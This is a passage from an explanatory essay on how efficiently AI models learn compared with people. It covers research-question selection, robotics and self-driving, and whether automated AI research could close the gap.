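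How fast this ability is growing depends on the measure. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not sped up recently. Both can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. If each doubling of compute adds three points to the score, a researcher who is twice as efficient finishes only three points ahead. But for a company that is short of compute, doubling the efficiency of its experiments is worth as much as doubling its chips.

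TasteVal gives models the problems to solve, and models seem weaker at choosing problems themselves. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals, and estimated that another researcher would agree with their choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is little better than chance, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since a whole field can favour the wrong questions.

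Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They expect AI to go on improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

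The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. One round of rejected papers shows where agents stood at the time, but not whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with newer models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very fast even though its freelance projects are much harder to verify than proofs, which is evidence against a growing gap. Choosing what to study is the best example of a skill that lags behind.

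A shortage of reliable feedback limits how well models can learn to choose research questions. A proof checker returns a result within hours or days, but researchers may need years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and they seldom record the questions they decided against. More compute does not make this feedback arrive sooner. To learn from the little that exists, models would have to become more sample-efficient.

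### Robots and cars

Robots lag behind software, even after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". A learner as efficient as a person could manage with the existing recordings, which are not enough for today's learners.

Trial and error is also much slower for a robot than for a program, which can attempt a coding problem thousands of times at once. One robot needs about 17 hours to attempt a one-minute task 1,000 times, and somebody may have to put the objects back after each attempt. Simulation helps where it is accurate. Waymo, for instance, trains its driving software in a generated world that imitates the readings from its cars' cameras and laser sensors.

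Driving is the physical skill for which companies have collected the most data, and the small size of the onboard model may now be what limits reliability. The essay on the sample efficiency gap argues that more miles of data cannot overcome this limit, so fully solving self-driving might require better computers in the cars. Companies could test this by giving some cars a larger model trained on the same miles.

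Most other physical work has neither the data nor the simulators that driving has, so learning efficiency is the main limit. Forecasts for robotics differ. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected robotics to start working "much, much faster than people expect". Byrnes expects that the right kind of AI would need no robotics project, because it would learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do. A clear test would be whether a general model can do this. If it could, the gap with people would have closed for one of the skills where it is now widest.

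### Whether AI can remove the limit itself

According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn efficiently. If this succeeds, the gap may delay AGI only briefly. Forethought expects data shortages to make each step of such progress perhaps 50% longer, but thinks the process would still speed up.

Bouchard calls the idea impossible, because research changes constantly and a system that cannot adapt from little data cannot do research. The mathematical proofs and TasteVal are evidence against this, since models that learn less efficiently than people in most respects have already done parts of research better than experts. Bouchard's objection is stronger for choosing research questions, where results so far are poor.

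Byrnes raises a more specific objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Today's models have fixed parameters, and he argues that they therefore can't imitate a learner whose parameters change over millions of steps, since they have only their temporary internal states to work with. One reply is that developers can let a model learn something during a session and then train a new version that knows it from the start. The argument therefore applies more to a single frozen model than to a company that keeps training new ones.

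The industry also disagrees about how hard such continual learning is. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was easier than it seems. Transformer reports that Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. By late 2026 the newest models could improve at a board game by practising and taking notes. This is progress, but their parameters did not change.

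Learning efficiency suits automated researchers because a computer can measure it. An agent can train a small model with a new method on a fixed amount of text and compare its score with that of an existing method. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and checking on a large one takes far more computation. A good score on familiar kinds of test also doesn't show that the model will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly.

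If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm is simple and needs little compute, automated researchers have a better chance of finding it than he allows. He expects the discovery to come from people experimenting with toy models, and such experiments are cheap. At $2 an hour, the 40 chip-hours allowed for a TasteVal problem cost $80, so a million such projects would cost $80 million in chip time, a small fraction of the estimated cost of training GPT-6 Astra. But automated researchers could still fail by choosing the wrong things to try. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns, and an agent that cannot tell a promising question from a dull one could run a million experiments without getting closer.
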